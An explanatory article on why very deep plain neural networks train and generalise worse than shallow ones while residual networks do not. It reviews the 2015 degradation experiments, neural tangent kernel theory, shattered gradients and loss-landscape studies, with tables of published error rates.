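# Why very deep plain neural networks do worse than shallow ones, and residual networks do not

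## Plain networks, residual networks and two ways to do badly on new data

A residual network is a neural network in which each small group of layers adds its output to its own input and passes the sum to the next group. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) proposed the design at Microsoft Research in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, after finding that a plain network, which lacks these additions, can get worse at recognising images when it has more layers. The additions take almost no computation, so it is surprising that they matter so much, and researchers still disagree about why. One view is that very deep plain networks are hard to train. Another is that the differences between images fade as the signal passes through many layers. A third, based on the mathematics of very wide networks, is that deep plain networks can fit their training images perfectly and still fail on new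 ones. A fourth is that a residual network acts as a large collection of shallow networks whose outputs are combined. Most of the experiments behind these views date from 2015 to 2022.

### Layers, weights and training

A neural network turns an input (here, the pixel values of an image) into an output (here, a score for each possible label) in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and applies a simple function to each result. In most of these experiments that function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a function like this between them, two multiplications in a row would amount to a single multiplication by a different table, so extra layers would add nothing to what the network can compute.

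A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of units (outputs) in each layer. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which each output depends on a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. Each set of weights produces one channel, and the width of these networks is the number of channels.

Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. The spread of that distribution has to shrink like 1/√width, or the signal would grow from layer to layer, because a unit that adds up 1,000 random terms typically gets a total ten times larger than a unit that adds up ten.

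Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right labels, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each update moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate. In practice each update uses a small random batch of images. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, He and colleagues used batches of 256 and up to 600,000 updates.

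### The two kinds of block

Write F for what a few consecutive layers do to their input x. In a plain network, which papers also call a feedforward or vanilla network, the next layers receive only the result:

y = F(x)

In a residual network they receive the input as well:

y = x + αF(x)

The shortcut is the path that carries x forward unchanged. The layers in F form the residual branch, and α is the branch scale. If every weight in F is zero, the plain block outputs zero, while the residual block passes x along. A plain block can pass x along only if training finds weights that copy the input.

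In the original design, F has two or three layers, α is 1, and another ReLU follows the addition. The shortcut has no weights of its own, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of weights. When x and F(x) differ in size, they either padded x with zeros or multiplied it by a small extra table of weights.

Theorists often prefer a smaller α. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, set α = L^(−γ) for a network of L blocks, with γ between 0.5 and 1. With 100 blocks, α is between 0.01 and 0.1, which keeps the signal from growing too large as the branches add to it. A theorem about residual networks with a small α therefore does not necessarily apply to the networks engineers built in 2015.

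Both kinds of network usually also contain batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster. Take one unit and look at its values across the current batch of images. Batch normalisation subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here σ² is the variance over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network then multiplies x̂ by a trainable scale and adds a trainable shift, so it can undo the rescaling if that helps. Because the variance is computed over the batch, the output for one image during training depends slightly on the other images in its batch. At test time the network uses fixed averages instead. With batch normalisation, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one fourteenth of the training steps. The plain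 networks in the 2015 comparison by He and colleagues already had batch normalisation after every convolution.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two standard image collections in this literature, has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of the images and test them on the other 10,000. The training error is the share of training images that a network misclassifies, the test error is the same share for the test images, and the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

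Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a small gap between training and test error doesn't show how low either error is. A classifier that guesses at random has a gap of about zero, though both its errors are high.

The other extreme is interpolation, which means fitting every training example, so that the training error is zero or nearly zero. In classical statistics, a perfect fit suggests that the model has fitted noise. Deep networks often interpolate and still do well on new images, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. But interpolation is not always benign. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard networks reached zero training error on images with randomly assigned labels, but their test error was no better than chance because the labels had nothing to do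 with the images.

Now imagine two networks, A and B, which both get 30% of the test images wrong.

| | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 28% | 30% | 2 points |
| Network B | 0% | 30% | 30 points |

The two networks have equal test errors, and A has the smaller gap between training and test error, but they need different repairs. Network A makes mistakes on the images it was trained on, so more images of the same sort would probably do little for it. It needs longer training, a different learning rate, better starting weights, or a design that gradient descent can train. These changes would do little for B, which already labels every training image correctly. B might improve with more images, flipped and cropped copies of the ones it has, a penalty on large weights, or a design that fits the training images in a way that works better on new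 ones.

Better training could bring A's training error down to zero but leave its test error at 30%, which would put A in the same position as B. A high training error shows that something went wrong in fitting the data, but not how well the network would do on new data once that was fixed.

Some writers use "generalisation" to mean the test error, and others use it to mean the gap between training and test error. Huang and colleagues write that very deep plain networks yield "worse generalization performance than their shallow counterparts", citing the 2015 paper by He and colleagues. That is true of the test error, but He and colleagues reported a rise in training error and wrote that the problem was "not caused by overfitting". Their deep plain networks looked like A, so a theory of why deep plain networks end up like B could be correct and still not explain the 2015 result.

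### Prediction by similarity

The theory treats a network as a form of kernel regression, a much older and simpler method. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input by adding up its similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a coefficient. The method chooses the coefficients so that its predictions match the labels of the training examples.

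Suppose there are two training images, a cat with label +1 and a dog with label −1. Each has similarity 1 to itself, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. The coefficients that fit both labels are +2 for the cat and −2 for the dog, since the sum is 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the cat and 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1 for the dog. A new image with similarity 0.7 to the cat and 0.4 to the dog gets 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is closer to the cat's label than to the dog's.

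With many training images X and labels Y the same calculation reads:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

K(X, X) is the table of similarities among the training images, and K(x, X) is the list of similarities between the new image and each of them. The choice of K determines how the method treats new images. If the new image above had been equally similar to the cat and the dog, the answer would have been 0. A kernel that did this for every new image would still fit the training set perfectly but would predict nothing about new images. Huang and colleagues' argument about very deep plain networks depends on this possibility.

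### Why a very wide network can behave this way

The link to neural networks comes from following a single step of gradient descent. Suppose that on a training image x′ the output is too high by an amount r. Gradient descent (with a squared-error loss) moves each weight by −η × r × the sensitivity of the output for x′ to that weight. This also changes the output for any other image x. To find out by how much, multiply each weight's movement by the sensitivity of the output for x to the same weight, and add up over all the weights:

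change in f(x) ≈ −η × r × K(x, x′)

K(x, x′) is the sum, over all weights, of the sensitivity at x times the sensitivity at x′. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this function, which is called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two images count as similar when the same changes to the weights push both outputs in the same direction.

This is true of any network for one small step. The sensitivities change as the weights change, so the kernel is different at the next step. But if the kernel stayed fixed, training would repeat the same simple calculation until the training error was gone, and on average over random starting weights the network would end up at the kernel regression formula above. Jacot and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks (those without convolutions), as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of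 training approaches a definite formula and stays fixed during training. For a plain network, this formula depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights, so theorists can use it to study the effect of depth.

Rough arithmetic shows why each weight has to move less in a wider network, and so why the sensitivities change less. Suppose a network has width 10,000, and its final layer adds up 10,000 terms, each multiplied by 1/√10,000 = 1/100 to keep the total at a sensible size. Each final weight starts out at a size of about 1. If each one moves by 1/100 in the helpful direction, it changes the output by about 1/100 × 1/100. The 10,000 changes add up to about 1, which is a large change in the output, although each weight has moved by only about 1%. At a width of 100, the same change in output would require each weight to move by about 10%.

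Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, tested how well this holds for networks of finite width. They trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, along with a version whose sensitivities were fixed at their starting values. The two had closely matching outputs and accuracy curves. The theory assumes a learning rate below a certain threshold. In their other tests, the match improved with width and worsened with more training data.

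The two failures also have different causes in the kernel picture. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, show that the training error splits into components that shrink at different speeds, which depend only on K(X, X), the similarities among the training images. If some components shrink extremely slowly, the network never fits its training data and looks like A. Predictions on new images also depend on K(x, X). If K(x, X) carries no useful information, the network fits its training data but predicts new images badly, like B.

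### When the weights do move

All of this holds only if the weights barely move during training, which researchers call the lazy regime. A network in this regime cannot learn features, meaning that its hidden layers respond to an image after training almost exactly as they did at random initialisation. Even infinitely wide networks can avoid this regime. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain that scaling the final layer's weights like 1/width instead of the usual 1/√width makes the weights move further to compensate, so the network learns features. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), such networks can outperform lazy ones. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that networks used in practice are often far from the lazy limit. There is some disagreement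 about how much that limit rules out, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a way to recover learned features even there.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) measured how much worse networks do on CIFAR-10 when training is lazy. They took widened versions of two image classifiers, the plain VGG-11 and a residual network, and multiplied their outputs by ten million. With this scaling, tiny changes to the weights change the output a great deal, so training stays lazy. They compared these "linearised" networks with the same designs trained normally.

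| Network in Chizat and colleagues | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (VGG-11), linearised | 39.0% | 38.3% | −0.7 |
| Plain (VGG-11), standard | 0.1% | 10.3% | 10.2 |
| Residual, linearised | 45.0% | 43.3% | −1.7 |
| Residual, standard | 0.6% | 9.0% | 8.4 |

The linearised networks have the smaller gaps but are far worse classifiers, and they are real examples of network A. In theory, a linearised network with this many weights can fit all its training images, but some components of the error shrink so slowly that more than a third of the images were still misclassified when training stopped. The particular designs may be partly responsible, since another group built a linearised convolutional network specifically to avoid the slow components and reached a test error of 22.6% without using altered copies of the training images. That is still more than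 twice the error of the standard VGG-11.

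## What the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments measured

Chizat and colleagues forced networks to train lazily, and the resulting networks misclassified many of their own training images. Deep plain networks can have a similar problem under ordinary training. Adding layers to a plain network that is already deep increases its training error, an effect researchers call degradation. Kaiming He and colleagues measured it most thoroughly, but two earlier projects, one of them by two members of the same team, had already observed it.

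### Earlier reports of degradation

In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, He and Sun (2014) looked for the most accurate ImageNet classifier they could build with a fixed amount of computation. They usually gained accuracy by adding layers and using narrower layers or smaller filters to keep the computation constant, but accuracy stopped improving in some of their deepest designs. To test whether the narrower layers or the depth caused this, they took a network with nine convolutional layers and stacked copies of the last one on top, without shrinking any layers or filters.

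Adding four layers to He and Sun's network lowered its top-1 error (the share of images for which its highest-scoring label is wrong) from 34.5% to 33.9%. With eight extra layers, the error was slightly higher, at 34.2%, though still below the original network's. The training error was clearly higher too, so He and Sun ruled out overfitting as the cause.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, found a much larger effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained fully connected networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers and compared only the training loss, so that differences in generalisation would not affect the result. For each depth, they tried 40 random combinations of learning rate, momentum, activation function and other settings, and used the best one. The 10-layer plain network trained very well, and deeper ones did much worse. Without this search,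 a badly chosen learning rate could have explained the failure.

Their remedy was the highway network, a close relative of the residual network. A highway layer computes

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

where H is an ordinary layer and T, the gate, is a trainable function with values between 0 and 1. When T is near 0 the layer copies its input, and when T is near 1 it behaves like a plain layer. Srivastava and colleagues started the gates nearly closed, so at first every layer mostly copied. To keep the number of weights about equal, they gave the plain layers 71 units and the highway layers 50. The 100-layer highway network trained about as well as the 10-layer plain one. Two months later the same three researchers repeated the comparison with 100 settings in *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), and the 100-layer plain network's loss was more than 100 times that of its highway counterpart.

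A 19-layer highway network with about 2.3 million weights also did well on new images, reaching 92.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier plain network of the same depth had reached 91.61%, but only when a trained shallower network guided its training. However, Kaiming He and colleagues noted that highway networks had not yet shown accuracy gains beyond 100 layers.

### Matched networks on ImageNet

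He and colleagues began with plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, most of which used 3 × 3 filters. Whenever a network halved the height and width of its outputs, it doubled the number of channels, which kept the computation per layer the same. The 34-layer network needed 3.6 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a leading plain network of the time. For the residual versions, they added a shortcut around every pair of 3 × 3 layers. These shortcuts had no weights and filled any added channels with zeros, so each residual network had the same depth and number of weights as its plain counterpart.

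All four networks went through the same training:

- Each training image was a random 224 × 224 crop of a randomly resized picture, sometimes mirrored, with small random changes of colour.
- The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten whenever the error stopped improving.
- Momentum of 0.9 carried part of each update over into the next, and a weight decay of 0.0001 pulled the weights slightly towards zero.
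- They did not use dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting that switches off random units during training.

The limit of 600,000 updates is about 120 passes through the training set. He and colleagues measured test error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, averaging each network's scores over ten crops of each image.

| Depth | Plain, top-1 error | Residual, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
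| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer plain network's test error was 0.6 percentage points higher than the 18-layer one's, a difference of 300 of the 50,000 images. That alone would be fairly weak evidence. The training curves are more convincing, because the 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, and its test error was 2.85 points lower. At 18 layers the shortcuts made almost no difference to the final error, although the residual network learned faster early on.

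Having a shortcut mattered much more than its form. When He and colleagues replaced the zero-padding in the shortcuts with small trained weight matrices, the 34-layer network's error fell from 25.03% to 24.52%. Using these matrices on every shortcut reduced it to 24.19%.

For networks of 50 or more layers, He and colleagues changed the block to save computation. The new block had three layers: a 1 × 1 convolution that reduced the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution, and another 1 × 1 convolution that restored them. The top-1 error was 22.85% at 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152. The improvement from 34 to 50 layers reflects both the added depth and the new block, but the block is the same from 50 to 152 layers, and the error still falls by 1.42 points. He and colleagues gave no ImageNet error rates for plain networks of these depths, noting only that plain networks built from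 the three-layer block also degrade.

Later papers often cite two other figures from the same work. The 152-layer network's error is 19.38% when its scores are averaged over several image sizes, which is the figure Huang and colleagues quote. The 3.57% error that won the 2015 ImageNet competition came from six networks combined. It is a top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the right label is not among the five highest-scoring ones.

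### Why the deeper network should have trained at least as well

A higher training error in the deeper network is odd, because the deeper network can do everything the shallower one can. A 34-layer network could match a trained 18-layer plain network if 18 of its layers were copies of that network's layers and the other 16 were identity layers, which pass their input on unchanged. A ReLU layer can act as an identity layer because its inputs come from an earlier ReLU and so are never negative. A weight of 1 from each channel to itself, and 0 everywhere else, reproduces each number, and max(0, z) then leaves it unchanged. Batch normalisation rescales the values, but its trainable scale and shift can undo this almost exactly.

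The 34-layer network could copy the layers of the 18-layer one and have its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. It would then give every image the same scores and have the same training error, so its best possible training error can't be higher than the 18-layer network's.

Gradient descent starts from random weights and may never come near the solution that copies the shallower network. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that it could not find an equally good solution, or could not find one in a feasible time. The degradation remained when they trained with three times as many updates, so slightly too little training is an unlikely explanation, though a vastly longer run might still catch up.

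The argument also applies only to training error. A deeper network that copied the shallow one would match it on test images too, but gradient descent could find different weights that fit the training images equally well and do worse on the test images.

A residual block can easily copy its input, because training only has to push the output of its branch towards zero. He and colleagues did not expect identity layers to be the best solution in practice, but they suspected that good layers change their input only a little. Their measurements fit this idea. Layer outputs, measured before the shortcut was added, were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in the deeper residual networks.

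Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, showed that a good solution was available to a plain network that failed to find it. They simplified both kinds of network by removing batch normalisation and putting a shortcut around every layer. With these changes, a residual layer is a plain layer with 1 added to the weights that connect each channel to itself at the centre of the filter, so every residual network has a plain twin that computes the same thing. They trained three versions on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data: plain networks with the usual random starting weights, residual networks, and plain networks whose starting weights made them twins of the residual ones.

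| Depth | Plain, usual start: training loss, test error | Residual: training loss, test error | Plain, twin start: training loss, test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 0.072, 12.6% | 0.043, 11.3% | 0.041, 11.2% |
| 32 layers | 0.123, 13.5% | 0.048, 11.4% | 0.049, 10.9% |
| 44 layers | 0.495, 22.1% | 0.074, 11.8% | 0.073, 11.6% |

Yu and Tomasi traced the small differences between the last two versions to rounding. With exact arithmetic, the two would have trained identically. A 44-layer plain network could therefore reach an 11.6% test error, but with the usual initialization it reached 22.1%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the network with the usual initialization would train only at a learning rate ten times lower than the others.

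### Up to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 images are small enough to allow experiments with much deeper networks. He and colleagues used networks with 6n + 2 layers: one convolution, then 2n layers at each of three grid sizes (32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, with 16, 32 and 64 channels), then a final layer that scores the ten classes. They trained with batches of 128 for 64,000 updates, or about 164 passes through the training images, and used shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 32,000 updates and again after 48,000. The shortcuts had no weights, so each residual network again had exactly as many weights as the plain network of the same depth.

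On CIFAR-10, the plain networks' training error rose as depth increased from 20 to 32, 44 and 56 layers. The 110-layer plain network had an error above 60%, so high that He and colleagues left it off their graph. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an error of 90%.

The residual networks kept improving up to 110 layers:

| Residual network | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
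| 32 layers | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
| 44 layers | 0.66 million | 7.17% |
| 56 layers | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 layers | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 layers | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The 6.43% error is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. The 110-layer network needed a lower learning rate, 0.01, for roughly the first 400 updates.

The 1,202-layer network reached a training error below 0.1%, much like the 110-layer network. Its test error was 1.5 points higher (1.3 against the 110-layer network's five-run average), almost entirely because of a wider generalisation gap. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network has nearly 400 weights for every training image and they had not used strong regularisation such as dropout. A later residual design with about 1,000 layers reached a test error of 4.92%, so a thousand layers need not be too many for CIFAR-10.

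### How much of the plain networks' error is a failure to fit

He and colleagues plotted the plain networks' training errors. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained the same kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and listed the final numbers, so the gap can be calculated by subtraction. They trained for longer (300 passes) and used a weight decay five times as strong.

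| Network in Li and colleagues | Initial learning rate | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.18% | 7.62 |
| Plain, 56 layers | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.31% | 6.82 |
| Plain, 56 layers | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.83% | 10.13 |
| Plain, 110 layers | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.44% | 7.71 |
| Residual, 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.37% | 7.08 |
| Residual, 56 layers | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.89% | 5.84 |
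| Residual, 110 layers | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.79% | 5.75 |

The 110-layer plain network has a test error 8.26 percentage points higher than the 20-layer one and a training error 8.17 points higher, so almost all of the extra test error comes from fitting the training images less well. Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer plain network at all, even with very low learning rates.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the 56-layer plain network misclassified 6.5% of its training images. At 0.01 it fitted nearly all of them, and its test error fell to 10.83%. That is still 2.65 points worse than the 20-layer network, but almost all of the difference now comes from a larger gap between training and test error. The same design can therefore either fit its training images poorly or generalize poorly, depending on the learning rate. The lower learning rate may have widened the gap by itself, and without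 a 20-layer plain network trained at 0.01 for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the widening is due to depth.

The residual networks fitted almost all their training images at every depth, so their training error had little room to fall. Their test error still fell by 1.58 points between 20 and 110 layers, mostly because the gap between training and test error narrowed. Extra depth therefore helped these networks generalise, in the strict sense of narrowing that gap.

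Depth can also hurt a plain network that has fitted its training data perfectly. The experiments in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) used fully connected networks that all reached zero training error and the same tiny training loss, so any differences in test error came from how well they generalized. Without shortcuts, test error was lowest at 3 layers and rose with more depth. With shortcuts around every other layer, it was lowest at about 21 layers and then rose again. The 2015 designs were convolutional, so these depths don't carry over to them.

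### Later repetitions and retellings

Recent experiments have again found that shortcuts help, though they don't always show why. In *ResNet* (2025), an 18-layer residual network did better on held-out CIFAR-10 images than the same network without shortcuts. On ImageNet in 2015, shortcuts had made almost no difference at that depth, and higher accuracy on held-out images doesn't by itself show whether they helped with fitting or with generalisation. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) includes 48 training runs on CIFAR-10 with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across the patches. Two of the eight nine-layer networks without shortcuts collapsed to chance accuracy, and no network with shortcuts did. Those two seem to have failed in training, at a depth where plain convolutional networks train easily.

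Some retellings of the 2015 finding are misleading, including Huang and colleagues' phrase about generalisation. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) correctly reports that training accuracy fell as He and colleagues added layers, but attributes this to "reasons related to overfitting". Overfitting means fitting the training images too closely, which would raise training accuracy. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) correctly describes degradation as a rise in training error and an optimisation problem, but attributes it to gradients that shrink or blow up as they pass through the layers. He and colleagues had checked the gradients in their plain networks and thought this explanation unlikely.

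Li and colleagues also blur the difference between fitting and generalising by sometimes calling the test error "generalization error". Yu and Tomasi kept the two apart, using "degradation" for the rise in training loss with depth. They said that residual networks generalise better only in that they make fewer mistakes on new images at the same training loss. To check the claim about generalising, they trained 13 plain and 13 residual networks of 20 layers for 1,200 passes, long enough for both to reach a very low loss. At equal training loss, the residual networks had lower test error.

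## The view that deep plain networks are hard to optimise

Good weights existed for the 44-layer plain network that Yu and Tomasi trained, but gradient descent did not find them from the usual random start. On the optimisation view, deep plain networks in general have this problem. He and colleagues took this view in 2015 without knowing the cause, which later researchers have looked for in the gradients and in the shape of the loss.

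### Learning a correction to the identity

He and colleagues began with a change of variable. Suppose the best thing for a few layers to compute is some function H(x). A plain block has to learn H itself. A residual block adds x to its output anyway, so its branch only has to learn the difference:

F(x) = H(x) − x

If the best mapping H is close to the identity, the residual F is close to zero, so small starting weights are already nearly right. For example, if a channel's best output is 1.1 times its input, a plain layer has to move the relevant weight from a small random value to 1.1, while a residual branch has to move it to 0.1. He and colleagues compared this to preconditioning, which means rewriting a numerical problem to make it easier to solve. Some solvers for physics equations work on the differences between a coarse grid and a fine one, and they converge much faster than solvers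 that don't.

The argument holds only if the best H is near the identity. The small layer outputs in He and colleagues' trained residual networks show that a good solution lies there, but the best one may be elsewhere, because training tends to end near where it started. In one of Yu and Tomasi's 32-layer plain networks, which started out equivalent to a residual network, the weights that copy each channel began at about 1, and their most common value was still about 0.9 after 200 passes through the data. In another, which had the usual starting weights, one weight was larger than 0.7 before training and 26 were afterwards.

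He and colleagues saw no advantage from a residual branch with a single layer, which makes the block nearly an ordinary linear layer. But Yu and Tomasi used only single-layer branches and found that they helped, though they had also removed batch normalisation.

### The size of the gradients

Training computes gradients by working backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies the gradient by some factor. A factor of 0.9 per layer leaves about 0.003% of the gradient after 100 layers, and a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger. These problems, called vanishing and exploding gradients, were the obvious possible explanations in 2015 for why very deep plain networks did worse than shallow ones.

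He and colleagues doubted that the gradients were vanishing. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, which keeps the forward signal from vanishing, and the backward gradients had healthy sizes when they checked. The 34-layer plain network was also fairly accurate. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was within half a percentage point of VGG-16's, a standard network of the time. They guessed that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work.

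Others think He and colleagues dismissed gradients as a cause too quickly. Philipp, Song and Carbonell, in *Gradients explode*, report that gradients still explode in several popular fully connected designs, even with batch normalisation, and that this limits how deep a network can usefully be. Residual networks have much lower gradients. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017), a fuller account of the work, says it was too optimistic to claim in 2015 that careful initialisation and normalisation had largely solved the problem. The exploding gradients were found in fully connected networks, so they don't overturn the check that He and colleagues made on their own convolutional ones.

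According to *Towards Understanding the Optimization Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2025), several quantities computed from the gradients of untrained networks fall rapidly as layers are added, unless the network has shortcuts. *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) has a related theorem about a matrix of the network's sensitivities. Under its assumptions, a bound on the logarithm of the matrix's largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to depth for a residual network but stays constant for a plain one. The paper presents this result as an addition to the vanishing-gradient explanation.

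### Shattered gradients

Gradients of a reasonable size can also be of little use if they point in unrelated directions for similar inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, first showed this in a toy network that takes one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. Before any training, they computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope resembles a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar slopes. With 24 plain layers, it resembles white noise, so the slopes at neighbouring inputs are unrelated. The slope of a 50-layer residual network behaves in a way that is between these two.

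These slopes are with respect to the input, but the same shattering affects the slopes with respect to the weights, which training uses. One factor in the gradient for a weight is the slope of the output with respect to the unit that the weight feeds. That unit is an input to the layers above it, so this slope shatters in the same way.

To measure the effect, write ∇ᵢ for the slope of the output with respect to some unit when the network receives input i. The correlation between the gradients for inputs i and j is

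R(i, j) = E[∇ᵢ∇ⱼ] / √(E[∇ᵢ²] · E[∇ⱼ²])

where E is the average over random starting weights. A value of 1 means that the gradients always agree, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how R changes with depth by counting paths. The slope ∇ᵢ is a sum over the paths from the unit to the output that are open for input i, meaning that every ReLU on the path is switched on. Each open path contributes the product of its weights. The weights are random with mean zero, so the products for different paths are uncorrelated, and only paths open for both inputs contribute to E[∇ᵢ∇ⱼ]. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that each input switches on half the units in every layer and that a quarter are on for both. Each layer then halves the fraction of i's open paths that are also open for j, so after L layers the correlation is 1/2^L. The variance of each gradient stays at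 1 at any depth, so a check of gradient sizes, like the one in 2015, would not reveal the problem.

Each block of a residual network has a shortcut, which is always open, as well as a branch. Together they multiply the variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, where the first term in each sum comes from the shortcut and the second from the branch. The correlation after L blocks is therefore (3/4)^L, which still decays exponentially, and the gradients now also explode.

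Batch normalisation in the branches rescales each branch's input to a fixed size. The signal on the shortcut grows as more branches add to it, so each later branch contributes a smaller share of the total. The l-th block therefore multiplies the correlation by about 1 − 1/(2l), and the product of these factors over L blocks shrinks only like 1/√L.

| Layers (L) | Plain, 1/2^L | Residual, no batch normalisation, (3/4)^L | Residual, batch normalisation, about 1/√L |
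|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.10 |

A smaller branch scale α helps further. With α = 0.1, the predicted correlation at 100 layers is 0.7. In a modified highway network that multiplies the shortcut by √(1 − 1/L) and the branch by √(1/L), the correlation doesn't decay with depth and settles at 1/√e, or about 0.61. But each layer contributes less as the network gets deeper.

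Batch normalisation seems to make the shattering worse in plain networks. Without it, each unit deep in the network is either on for every input or off for every input, so the network makes poor use of its ReLUs and behaves almost linearly. Batch normalisation turns most units on for about half the inputs, which uses the ReLUs much better but makes the pattern of which units are on look like random noise.

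Near-random gradients slow training because they mostly cancel when averaged over a batch. If a batch has 256 images whose gradients are equally long but unrelated, the average is only 1/16 (about 6%) as long as a single gradient. With a correlation of 0.14, as in the 50-layer residual network with batch normalisation, the average is about 38% as long. Momentum also works less well, because it relies on the last few gradients being a good guide to the next.

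Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images. The average gradient over a batch, relative to its spread, shrank much faster with depth in the plain networks. They also tried to remove the shattering directly, using a design in which each unit passes on both max(0, z) and max(0, −z). If the starting weights for the two halves are W and −W, the ReLUs cancel out and the layer is exactly linear at first:

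W·max(0, z) − W·max(0, −z) = Wz

A linear network has the same slope everywhere, so its gradients can't shatter. Plain networks of up to 198 layers that were initialised to be linear did about as well as residual ones. The standard plain network at 198 layers was less accurate than a purely linear classifier, which gets 40% accuracy.

That is good evidence that something about the initialisation matters, but the new initialisation changes more than the correlation. The comparison also uses accuracy on test images, so it doesn't separate fitting from generalising. The theory covers only untrained, fully connected networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on training as an open problem.

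### The shape of the loss surface

The loss is a function of all the weights, so one can think of it as a landscape in which training walks downhill. Li and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of this landscape. They took the trained weights θ* and two random directions δ and η, and plotted the loss at

θ* + aδ + bη

for a grid of values of a and b.

Slices like these can mislead, because a ReLU network can compute the same function with many different settings of its weights. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but a fixed step in a random direction is then tiny compared with the large weights and large compared with the small ones. Li and colleagues showed the problem on a nine-layer plain network, trained with batches of either 128 or 8,192 images. Without weight decay, the large-batch solution looked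 sharper, meaning that the loss rose more steeply around it, but with weight decay, the small-batch solution did. The small batches gave lower test error in both cases, so sharpness measured this way did not predict test error.

Their remedy, filter normalisation, rescales the random direction separately for each filter (the set of weights that produces one channel), so that it has the same length as the filter itself:

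d ← (d / ‖d‖) · ‖θ‖

Here d is the part of the direction that belongs to one filter, θ is that filter's weights, and ‖ ‖ is length. A step of 0.1 then changes each filter by 10% of its length. In plots drawn this way, the large-batch solutions looked somewhat sharper than the small-batch ones, consistent with their test errors.

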